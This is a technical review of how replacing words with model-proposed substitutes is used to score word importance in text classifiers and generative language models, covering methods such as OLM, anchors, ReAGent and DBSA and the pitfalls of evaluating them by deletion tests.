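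The axioms support OLM less than they may appear to. OLM satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, because it defines occluding a word as averaging over substitutes. Simple deletion satisfies the same four axioms, so they can't show that replacing a word is better than deleting it. Implementation Invariance holds for the formula, but two identical models can get slightly different scores if the random draws of substitutes differ.

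Linearity and Class Zero-Sum distinguish OLM from input marginalization, which uses log-odds scores. These scores don't satisfy Linearity, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. They satisfy Class Zero-Sum only when there are two labels. With three labels, as in SNLI, a word's log-odds scores don't generally add up to zero, so the experimenter has to calculate each label's score separately.

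### Mean, maximum and spread

An average can be small because every substitute changes the output a little, or because one changes it a lot and the rest hardly at all. OLM-S, a companion measure from Harbecke and Alt, distinguishes these cases. It is the standard deviation of the outputs over the substitutes:

spread = √[Σ p(w) × (f(x with w) − A)²]

In the worked example, the spread is 0.24, and most of it comes from "terrible". If every substitute had given an output of 0.78, the mean score would still be 0.12, but the spread would be zero.

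The spread at a position is the same whichever word the writer chose. Suppose four reviewers write "The acting is" followed by "great", "good", "fine" and "terrible" respectively. With the last word masked, BERT receives the same text each time, so it proposes the same substitutes, and the average output and the spread don't change. The scores below are for the positive label, and the largest drop is the original output minus the lowest output among the four substitutes.

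| Word in the review | Mean score | Largest drop | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| good | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| fine | −0.13 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| terrible | −0.68 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Harbecke considers the spread helpful alongside the mean, but does not suggest using it as a measure of a word's importance. If a neutral word has a mean score near zero, a large spread shows that the classifier would have responded to a more opinionated word in the same place.

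The maximum suits someone who wants to know whether any replacement can change the prediction. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, look for small edits that make a classifier give the wrong label. For each word, they choose the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. TextAttack, a software library for such attacks, implements their method with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. If "good" and "fine" are the available synonyms for "great", the maximum drop is 0.25. "Terrible" lowers the output much more, but it doesn't count because it isn't a synonym.

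The maximum does not weight substitutes by how likely they are, so one strange word can determine it. Adding candidates can raise it but never lower it, so a word with thirty synonyms has more chances of a high score than a word with two. Comparing words is fairer when each has the same number of candidates. The maximum also depends heavily on the label. For the positive label, the largest drop for "terrible" is zero because no substitute makes the review more negative. For the negative label, which the classifier would predict, the largest drop is 0.80.

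The choice of label matters most when the classifier is wrong. Kim and colleagues explain two classifiers' predictions for a positive review, "If Steven Soderbergh's 'Solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure". Both classifiers called it negative, so the scores were for the negative label. "Failure" scored highly, which suggests that the word outweighed the praise in "glorious". Scores for the correct label would instead show which words had counted towards a positive prediction.

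### Words of several tokens and repeated words

The experimenter has to mask the whole word, even if it consists of several tokens. BERT predicts one token for each [MASK], so if only one piece of "carburettor" is masked, the predictions will be fragments that fit the other pieces, and BERT will probably just restore the original word.

Seldon, a software company, handles this in its explanation library Alibi by replacing the first token with a single [MASK] and deleting the others. It also prevents the replacement model from proposing pieces of words. Each substitute is therefore one whole word, but the method can't propose words that BERT splits into pieces, which excludes many rare words. Harbecke suggests letting the replacement model build longer words piece by piece, using a search that keeps several partial words at a time, but didn't test this.

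The target model may split words differently from the replacement model. Kim and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using BERT's tokenizer for both. With an existing classifier, the experimenter should convert each edited input back to ordinary text and split it again with the classifier's own tokenizer.

Even with whole words, masking only one at a time restricts the substitutes. If someone masks "relies" in "The plot relies on coincidence", the remaining "on" favours verbs such as "depends" and rules out "avoids". Harbecke points out that such a preposition is part of the information the verb provides. Masking "relies on" together and allowing one or two words in its place would permit more substitutes, but the experimenter would then have to decide how to weight substitutes of different lengths.

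A repeated word can be scored by replacing one occurrence or all of them. One of Kim and colleagues' reviews begins "it's a lovely film with lovely performances". Replacing only the first "lovely" leaves the second to support the positive label, and the second may also help BERT guess the original word. Both effects lower the score, which measures what the first "lovely" adds to the second. To measure how much the classifier depends on "lovely" throughout the review, the experimenter has to replace both. Every occurrence of a person's name should get the same substitute, or the text will appear to mention two people. Different substitutes may sound more natural for an adjective.

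### Replacing several words at once

Repetition is one case of a more general problem. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb and moving film" an output of 0.95. Replacing either "superb" or "moving" with a neutral substitute leaves the output at 0.95, because the other word is enough to produce it. Replacing both lowers the output to 0.10.

| Words replaced | Output if either word suffices | Output if both are needed |
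|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| "moving" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When either word is enough for the classifier, replacing one scores 0 and replacing both scores 0.85, so testing only single words would suggest that neither matters. When the classifier needs both words, replacing either one scores 0.85, and so does replacing both. The single scores then add up to 1.70, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. Shapley values give each word 0.425 in both cases, so they show that the words matter but not whether the classifier needs both or just one.

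Harbecke and Alt expect this to matter more in long texts, where replacing one word probably has little effect. A low score in a long text is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use the word, especially if other words convey the same information.

To replace two words together, the experimenter masks both and uses BERT to fill the first gap. For each choice of first word, the experimenter runs BERT again to fill the second gap and multiplies the two probabilities. Seldon's library can do this, but by default it fills all the gaps at once because that is considerably faster.

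Filling the gaps all at once produces more odd combinations than filling them one at a time. As an invented example, suppose that in "The acting is [MASK] and [MASK]", BERT gives the first gap "great" with probability 0.6 and "poor" with 0.4. After "great", it gives "moving" 0.9 and "dull" 0.1. After "poor", it gives "moving" 0.2 and "dull" 0.8. Without knowing the first word, the best estimate for the second is 0.62 for "moving" and 0.38 for "dull".

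| Pair | Filled in turn | Filled at once |
|---|---|---|
| great and moving | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| great and dull | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| poor and moving | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| poor and dull | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Filling the gaps one after another mixes praise and criticism in 14% of the pairs, compared with 48% when filling them simultaneously. With simultaneous filling, the classifier's response to phrases like "great and dull" would strongly influence the score, even though reviewers seldom write them.

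Filling the gaps in turn may give a different probability for the same pair of replacements if the second gap is filled first, because BERT's predictions for different gaps don't have to be consistent with each other. Harbecke warns that the replacement model's errors probably accumulate as the number of gaps grows. When Kim and colleagues replace words one after another to test their scores, they stop at 20% of the tokens, because BERT learned to fill gaps in texts that were mostly intact.

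Replacing more words also tends to change the output more, whichever words they are. Chen and colleagues' training method therefore compares the joint score of the marked keywords with that of an equal number of randomly chosen other words. The same comparison is useful in an explanation, because a joint score of 0.40 for five words means little if five random words also score 0.40.

### The number of runs

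Scoring a 20-word review with ten candidates per word takes 201 runs of the target model and 20 runs of the replacement model, one for each masked word. If the original word is among its own candidates, the target model's output for it is already known, which saves a run. Keeping 791 candidates per word, the average at Kim and colleagues' cut-off, raises the total to 15,821 runs of the target model.

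Sampling with OLM takes at most 2,001 runs for the same review, and usually fewer, because a word that comes up more than once needs only one run. Predictable positions need the fewest runs. In "good film, but very glum", BERT drew "but" 87 times out of 100, and those 87 draws need only one run.

Replacing several words at once soon takes many runs. A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words. With ten candidates for each gap, each pair takes 100 runs of the target model, or 19,000 for all the pairs. If BERT fills the gaps in turn, each pair also takes 11 runs of BERT. Five gaps with ten candidates each have 100,000 combinations, so the experimenter has to sample. A hundred random fillings take 100 runs of the target model and at most 401 of BERT, one for the first gap and up to 100 for each of the other four.

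That is the computation needed for a single group of five words, and somebody still has to choose the group. Twenty words can form more than a million groups of various sizes. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) say in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that an exact search for the words a model can do without is intractable, and that even approximate searches take a lot of computation. They add that finding such words doesn't prove that the model "knows" it can do without them. For example, a classifier may have used "superb" to reach its verdict even if "moving" alone would have produced the same verdict.

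### Keeping some words and replacing the rest

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. They call such a set an anchor. For a classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is "not" and "bad" together.

To test a set of words, Ribeiro and colleagues keep them in place and randomly replace others with words of the same part of speech, favouring those that are close in an embedding space. They then calculate

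precision = share of the edited inputs that get the same label as the original

A set of words is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. If several sets qualify, the preferred set is the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of randomly edited texts that contain its words. Short anchors usually have greater coverage.

Testing every set would take too long, so the search begins with no fixed words and adds one at a time. At each step, it looks for the word that raises precision most, concentrating its runs on the leading word and its closest rival until the difference is clear enough. It stops when the precision has reached 0.95 with high probability, since sampling can't make this certain.

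Anchors handle redundant words differently from single replacements. If either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive label, replacing only one of them gives a score of zero, but each is an anchor on its own. The search normally reports one anchor, though, so a reader who sees only "superb" won't learn that "moving" would also have been enough. If the classifier needs both words, the anchor contains both.

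The method can also show that a model needs surprisingly little of its input. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a system that answers questions about pictures. Given a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system correctly answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?"

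Precision counts labels, so it misses changes in confidence. If replacing the other words lowers the positive probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same and the precision is still 1. Precision also depends on how the other words are replaced. By default, Seldon's version gives each unfixed word a one-half chance of being replaced, so many words that influence the label may remain in the edited texts. It then picks each substitute from BERT's 100 most likely words, with the hundredth as likely to be picked as the first. Other settings could change the precision of the same set of words, so an anchor under one setting could narrowly fail to qualify under another.

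## Measuring the effect on generated text

A classifier chooses from a few labels, so an edit changes a few probabilities. A model that writes text can produce countless answers, may answer the same prompt differently each time, and can express one meaning in many wordings. The experimenter therefore has to decide which feature of the output to compare before scoring a word in the prompt.

### What to compare

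The simplest measure is the probability of the next token. If a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", a word's score is the probability of "yes" with the original word minus the probability of "yes" with the substitute. The model calculates this probability directly, so each version of the prompt needs only one run. But the measure works only if the first token gives the answer, and a model that reasons before answering may begin with "First" whether it concludes yes or no.

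A token's probability also mixes different kinds of evidence. In "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" favours any verb ending in "-ing", while "dog" favours "barking" in particular. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate the two by comparing the target token with a foil, a token that the model could have predicted instead:

contrastive score = [q(target, x) − q(target, x′)] − [q(foil, x) − q(foil, x′)]

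Here q is the model's output for a token, such as the logarithm of its probability, x is the original text and x′ is the edited text. Suppose the model gives these probabilities (invented):

| Text | P("barking") | P("crying") |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "dog" changed | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "from" changed | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Replacing either "dog" or "from" cuts the probability of "barking" to a tenth, so both words have an ordinary score of 2.30 in natural logarithms. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" scores 3.00 and "from" scores 0, because changing "from" makes both verbs less likely by the same factor. A different foil would give a different explanation. When Yin and Neubig used "walking", the important word was "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

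Yin and Neubig erased words by setting their embeddings to zero, but the formula works equally well when words are replaced instead. They tested it on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", where "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The models may not rely on the words that grammar makes decisive, so this test measures whether the scores are plausible more than whether they are faithful.

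For a longer answer, the experimenter can generate one response, keep it fixed, and measure how probable it is after each version of the prompt. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, average over the response's tokens:

V(prompt) = (1/T) × Σ log P(r_t | prompt, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens in the response and r_t is the token at position t. The importance score is V for the original prompt minus V for the edited one. Pan and colleagues removed whole sentences instead of replacing words. For 200 questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, people had marked their method's top-ranked sentence as supporting the answer in 78% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking.

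Averaging the change in log-probability across tokens can hide a decisive change in one of them. Suppose a 50-token response calls a drug "safe", and replacing a word in the prompt lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.1 while leaving the other 49 unchanged. The response's total log-probability falls by 2.20, but the average per token falls by only 0.044. Later sentences that repeat the claim may stay probable because the fixed response already contains "safe". Measuring the change at each token reveals such cases.

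Replacing a word in the prompt can also make a fixed response less likely without making its meaning less likely. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If an edit only moves probability from the first wording to the second, the advice hasn't changed. To check whether the advice changes, the experimenter can collect new responses to the original and edited prompts and compare their meanings.

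| Output measure | Access required |
|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | The probability of that token |
| Contrast between two tokens | The probabilities of both, even if one is unlikely |
| Probability of a fixed response | The probability of every token in a response that the experimenter supplies |
| Distribution of fresh responses | The ability to send prompts and collect answers |

Some providers don't report token probabilities, and others may report only those of the most likely tokens, which can leave out the foil. An auditor of such a system may have to rely on newly generated responses.

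### ReAGent

ReAGent uses substitution to score the words behind a single predicted token. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed it for models that write text. For each token to be explained, the program:

1. gives every token in the context a random starting score;
2. replaces a random 30% of them with RoBERTa's proposals;
3. measures Δp, the drop in the target token's probability;
4. adds log[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)] to the running score of each replaced token and subtracts the same amount from each of the others;
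5. converts the running scores to positive importance scores that add up to 1;
6. replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and stops if the target is still among the model's three likeliest next tokens, or otherwise returns to step 2.

Zhao and Shan run this three times with different random choices and average the results.

The replaced words all gain the same amount in a round, so it takes many rounds to show which of them mattered. Suppose replacing one word lowers the target's probability by 0.40 and no other word has any effect. The important word then gains about 0.25 per round on average, and every other word loses about 0.10. After ten rounds, the important word's final score is typically about 35 times that of any other word, and after twenty rounds about 1,200 times. The scores rank the words, but their size depends on how many rounds the program runs.

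The printed algorithm also has no step that prevents RoBERTa from proposing the original token again, so predictable words may score too low.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on GPT-2 (354 million and 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and three OPT models (350 million to 6.7 billion). They used two measures of faithfulness. One removes important information and gives a higher score when the prediction changes more, and the other keeps mainly important information and gives a higher score when the prediction changes less. When they averaged the results by dataset or by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its lead was less consistent in individual tests. On biographies with the smaller GPT-2, for example, LIME, which fits a simple model to many edited versions of the input, did much better than ReAGent on both measures.

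Both measures randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of replacing words. The share set to zero depends on the token's importance score. The evaluation therefore uses damaged inputs to test rankings obtained with natural substitutes, even though substitution is meant to avoid such inputs.

Another test, run only on the smaller GPT-2, left the embeddings intact. Each text contained a clue, such as "Japan" for the prediction "Tokyo", and an irrelevant sentence. ReAGent's top-ranked words included the clue in 93.0% of cases and included no words from the irrelevant sentence in 71.0%. Ranking words by the model's average attention weights did about as well, at 93.6% and 70.7%.

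The appendix compares three sources of substitutes. The ranges cover the six models:

| Source of substitutes | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 108–364 |
| Random words of the same part of speech | 1,554–2,810 |
| Random words from the whole vocabulary | 3,126–4,878 |

Random replacement words took far longer than RoBERTa's. Zhao and Shan ended each run after 5,000 rounds, so many of the runs with random words probably never met the stopping condition. But on the measure that removes important information, random words scored higher than RoBERTa's for all six models (6.91 against 2.74 with GPT-J). On the other measure, they scored higher for four models. Zhao and Shan describe the alternatives to RoBERTa as performing poorly, but their results are better evidence for its speed than for its faithfulness.

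The extra rounds may explain part of the random words' advantage. They concentrate the scores on fewer tokens. The removal measure sets a fraction of each token's numbers to zero, and that fraction equals the token's score. Because the scores add up to 1, this removes about one token's worth of numbers in total. Removing them all from one important token may change the prediction more than removing a few from every token.

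Even with RoBERTa, explaining a long answer takes a lot of computation because each predicted token needs its own scores. With three repetitions of 250 rounds per token, a 100-token answer takes 75,000 rounds, and each round runs the target model at least once.

### Using the target model's own probabilities

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores a prompt token by its effect on the probability of a whole fixed response:

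score = log[P(response | prompt) / D]

D = Σ B(w) × P(response | prompt with w in the gap)

The sum covers every token w in the model's vocabulary, and B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. This is input marginalization with a whole response as the output and the target model as its own replacement model. Bayes' rule lets a left-to-right model take account of the text after the gap, by making B(w) proportional to

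P(w | text before the gap) × P(text after the gap | text before the gap, w)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gap is in "The … barked". After "The", the model gives "man" a probability of 0.08 and "dog" 0.02. But it gives "barked" a probability of 0.05 after "The dog" and only 0.0005 after "The man". Multiplying the two probabilities for each candidate gives 0.00004 for "man" and 0.001 for "dog", so if these were the only candidates, "dog" would get 96% of the weight.

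Predictable words get low scores here too. The sum includes the original word, so D is at least B(original) × P(response | prompt), and the score can't exceed −log B(original). If the original word is "dog", the score is at most 0.04.

A token has a negative score if the response would be more likely with other tokens in its place. One prompt began with the heading "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits into two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, and the response was more likely with "entence" in its place. The model's original answer to the question in the prompt was muddled, but it became coherent when the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence" or to the nonsense word "Passentence".

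The researchers also compared their score with five other methods, including ReAGent, on six small models and seven prompts. They report that it did better than the others or nearly as well in most cases, and that it has no settings to choose, whereas ReAGent's results depend on how many tokens it replaces and how many rounds it runs. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking. The tests may also have favoured the new score, because such tests often track the log-probability of the whole response, which the score also uses.

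GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring a 40-token prompt requires about two million edited prompts. The researchers suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens, but this would add a cut-off to a method that otherwise has no settings to choose.

### Comparing sets of responses

Rauba and colleagues' method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), needs only the model's written answers. The experimenter:

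1. finds close substitutes for a word;
2. sends the original prompt and each edited prompt to the model many times (40 in the sample code);
3. converts each response to an embedding, so that responses with similar meanings lie close together;
4. calculates the energy distance between the two sets of embeddings;
5. tests whether chance could explain a distance that large;
6. averages the distances and the test results over the substitutes and over repeated occurrences of the word.

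The method calls for nearest neighbours in an embedding space, but in their experiments Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which they found worked better than an older embedding method.

The energy distance is 2A − B − C, where A is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and a response to the edited one. B is the average distance between two responses to the original prompt, and C is the same for the edited prompt. If A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.22, the energy distance is 0.18. Subtracting B and C accounts for the variation among responses to the same prompt.

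Rauba and colleagues measure distance by the angle between embeddings (cosine distance). When all embeddings have the same length, the formula simplifies to the squared distance between the two sets' average embeddings. The score therefore detects a shift in the average response but can miss a change in how much the responses vary. If the original prompt always produces a cautious answer and the edited prompt produces a firm yes half of the time and a firm no the other half, the averages may be close. Straight-line distance would detect the change, given enough responses. On Rauba and colleagues' prompts, the two kinds of distance gave similar results.

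The paper defines a word's sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the change to the word, but its algorithm and sample code leave out the division. This can change the ranking. Suppose the nearest substitute for "agreement" is 0.1 away and produces an energy distance of 0.02, while the nearest substitute for "California" is 0.4 away and produces 0.04. The published algorithm ranks "California" first. Dividing gives 0.20 for "agreement" and 0.10 for "California", which reverses the order. Without the division, words that have no close synonym tend to look more important.

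The significance test handles dependence between pairs correctly in the main version of the code. Forty responses to each prompt form 1,600 pairs between the two sets, but each response belongs to 40 of them, so one odd response affects 40 distances. The code pools all 80 responses, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates the energy distance, repeating the split 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that such a test is valid if the responses are interchangeable when the edit has no effect, so the pairs don't have to be independent.

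Rauba and colleagues also provide an alternative function that pools and shuffles the values of any two lists. Given lists of pairwise similarities, it treats the 1,600 pairs as separate observations and reports significant differences far too often.

Averaging the p-values causes the opposite problem, since it can hide an effect. If five substitutes have p-values of 0.002, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the average is 0.40, even though the first substitute probably matters. In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the five highest-scoring words and concluded that the model was stable, but averaged p-values are weak evidence of stability.

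The same words ranked differently in importance across seven models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The models may rely on different words, but random variation in the responses would also lower the correlations. Running the analysis twice on one model would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

### How many responses are needed

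Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" about half of the time, and the experimenter collects n responses to each of two prompts. The difference between the two shares of "yes" has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n). At the usual 5% level, chance can explain any difference smaller than 1.96 times that:

| Responses per prompt | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 |
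| 100 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

Halving the error takes four times as many responses. Even with 100 responses per prompt, the experiment would miss a true difference of 0.14 about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.20 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Making the model always choose its most likely token doesn't solve the problem. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes from always "yes" to always "no", even though the word had almost no effect on the probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that graphics processors can produce slightly different probabilities when they repeat the same calculation, so an answer this close might change even without an edit.

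Testing more words requires more responses and produces more false positives. A 40-word prompt with five substitutes per word has 200 edited versions, so collecting 100 responses for each version and 100 for the original takes 20,100 responses. If none of the words has any effect, 200 tests at the 5% level will still produce about ten significant results on average, and the largest difference will typically be around 0.2. An auditor who then reported only the word with the largest difference would probably be reporting a chance result.

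A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each p-value has to be 0.00025 or less, which raises the smallest significant difference from 0.14 to about 0.26. DBSA's 500 shuffles can't produce a p-value that small. The real arrangement counts as one of the possible shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Reaching 0.00025 would take at least 3,999 shuffles. It often takes fewer responses to screen all the words with a few responses each, then test the highest-scoring ones again with fresh responses. The new scores will usually be lower, because the screening favours words whose first scores were too high by chance.

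Combining the substitutes for each word also helps. *Forking Fast* (2026), a study of sampling in text generation, gives the variance of a weighted average of several sampled branches as

Σ (weight² × o × (1 − o)) / S

where o is the share of a given answer in each branch and S is the number of responses per branch. Five equally weighted substitutes with 100 responses each have a combined standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.050 for 100 responses to the original prompt. Most of the remaining noise therefore comes from the original, which every comparison uses. Collecting 400 more responses to it lowers the smallest significant difference for a word's average score from 0.11 to 0.06 and adds only 2% to the total number of responses. There are also only 40 tests instead of 200.

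### Replacing words in the model's own answer

A model uses its own earlier words as input when it generates the next ones, so a word in the answer can matter as much as one in the prompt. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this in GPT-3.5. They generated one answer and recorded the most likely alternative tokens at each position. For each alternative above a probability threshold, they kept the text before it, inserted the new token and had the model generate the rest many times. They used a second model to extract the final answers, so that they could compare how often each answer followed each token.

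Their example is a question about the British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. They call a token where such a switch happens a forking token. In one real case, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the outcomes shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Across seven tasks, they found many forking tokens, including punctuation marks and spaces.

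The substitutes come from the target model itself, so each one is a token that the model could plausibly have written there. The experimenter doesn't need a separate replacement model, but does need token probabilities and a way to make the model continue a partly written answer. The score also means something different from a prompt word's score. When someone edits a prompt word, the rest of the prompt stays the same. Here the model rewrites everything after the new token, so the score includes every later change that the token causes.

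Testing every position takes a lot of computation. For a 100-token answer, with three alternatives at each position and 30 continuations for each alternative, the model has to generate 9,000 continuations. *Forking Fast* reports that the outcomes change little between forking points, so it combines samples from neighbouring positions within each stable stretch.

Single tokens are a small unit for studying long reasoning, because a model can often express the same step in other words. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replaced whole sentences instead. They studied 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one. They then compared the final answers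 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ P(a) × log[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum is over every final answer a. P(a) is the share of a when the model writes a different sentence, and Q(a) is its share when the original stays. If the correct answer has a share of 0.5 with a different sentence and 0.8 with the original, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.22.

As with predictable words, the new sentence often meant the same as the old one. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations whose new sentence differed enough in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. This makes the comparison clearer but leaves less data where the model nearly always writes the same thing. If only ten of the 100 continuations qualify, the result is as noisy as one from ten samples.

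They also tried a method that takes less computation, interrupting the reasoning before and after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered most by that measure, while sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more when the model wrote full continuations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but if the plan already includes it, the model will usually redo it after someone removes it.

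*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that the content of any sentence in the reasoning can likewise reappear later, after the experimenter has replaced the sentence. The paper counts how many interventions it takes to keep the content out, and measures importance only when the content is absent from the whole solution. Otherwise, a sentence can score near zero because the model keeps generating its content again.

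## Testing whether replacement finds the important words better than deletion

Deletion and substitution often rank the words of a review differently, and nobody has a correct ranking to check them against. When Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four popular explanation methods to the same film-review sentence and BERT classifier, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence and two others gave it the lowest.

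### Removing the top-ranked words

The usual way to test a ranking is to edit the text again. The experimenter:

1. scores every word in the text;
2. removes the word with the highest score and records the classifier's probability for the label;
3. removes the next word, and continues until a fixed share of the text is gone;
4. plots the probability against the number of words removed and calculates the area under the curve.

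A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner. Suppose one ranking takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.50 and then to 0.30, while another takes it from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.30. The first curve has an average height of 0.57, and the second 0.67. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence after the top words are gone, and sufficiency, which is how well the prediction holds up when only the top words remain.

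Kim and colleagues argue against erasure, so they changed the test to replace the top words with words drawn from BERT's proposals instead of removing them. On 700 film-review sentences, the average area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for replacing words with [UNK] and 0.528 for zero erasure, which replaces words with the padding symbol. They didn't include plain deletion.

Kim and colleagues also used sentiment tags that people had attached to individual words. Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. Kim and colleagues count the lower score as better because a neutral word should contribute little to the model's prediction. But a method that gave every word a score of zero would do perfectly on this test, and input marginalization would give many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", low scores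 in any case because they are easy to predict.

Their remaining test doesn't favor low scores in this way. In 100 sentences, they measured what share of the words tagged as positive were among each sentence's ten highest-scoring words. The share was 72% for input marginalization and 64% for zero erasure. These sentences average about 20 words, so a random ranking would put roughly half of the positive words in the top ten.

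### Why the usual test is circular

Kim and colleagues' main test edits the text in the same way as their method. To see why this matters, suppose that deleting or replacing two words lowers a classifier's confidence by these amounts (invented):

| Word | Drop when deleted | Drop when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| stepping | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| good | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Deletion ranks "stepping" first, and substitution ranks "good" first. Deleting "stepping" produces a drop of 0.30, while deleting "good" produces a drop of only 0.10. Replacing "stepping" produces a drop of 0.01, while replacing "good" produces a drop of 0.20. Which ranking looks better therefore depends on whether the test deletes or replaces the top word.

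When a test deletes words, no ranking can do better than the deletion ranking at the first step. The deletion method has already tried removing each word on its own and ranked first the word whose removal caused the largest drop. Other rankings can do better only at later steps, because the effect of deleting a word may depend on which words are already missing.

Pham and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. They reproduced Kim and colleagues' result, added plain deletion to the comparison, and ran the test both ways. They used SST-2 and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have highlighted the important words. The table gives the areas under the curve, where lower is better:

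| Dataset | Edit used in the test | Input marginalization | Zero erasure | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Substitution | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | Substitution | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Input marginalization ranked first in every test that substituted words, but last in both tests that deleted them, where deletion ranked first. The same methods won on SST-2 when the substitutes came from RoBERTa instead of BERT. Pham and colleagues conclude that the test had made input marginalization falsely appear better, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency could be biased in the same way.

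Zero erasure came second in all four rows, although neither test used its edit. This suggests comparing deletion and substitution using a third kind of edit, such as attention masking. Attention masking would not be neutral either, because it puts no new word in the gap and so resembles deletion more than substitution. Zhao and Shan's evaluation of ReAGent, which zeroed parts of the embeddings, had a similar mismatch between the method's edit and the test's.

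Running the test under several edits shows how much the result depends on the edit, provided the results are reported separately. Liu and colleagues averaged over three edits, which hides this dependence. They also added a useful check on the sign of a score. They removed the word with the largest absolute score and tested whether the classifier's confidence moved in the direction the sign predicted. This catches methods that identify influential words but not whether those words count for or against the label. The check is circular if both the score and the test use deletion, because the score's sign is then the direction in which confidence moved.

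Kim and colleagues claimed that their method captures the importance of words more accurately than erasure does, but a test that only substitutes words can't establish such a general claim. A score might be expected to do well on the kind of edit used to compute it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of edits. The scores must predict the effects of those edits to within a stated tolerance, and the edits must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text during training. On this definition, deletion scores and substitution scores can each be faithful to their own kind of edit.

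### Retraining on the edited text

A second problem with tests that remove words is that they rely on inputs unlike the model's training data. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this their main drawback. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested the problem on images, in a setting where the researchers knew the correct scores by design. When the edits created inputs unlike the training data, the removal tests' rankings of explanation methods agreed much less with the rankings based on the correct scores.

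As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-ranked words from the training data as well and train a new classifier. The new classifier is used to gaps because it was trained on text that has them, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing words carried information about the label. Lower accuracy therefore means a better ranking.

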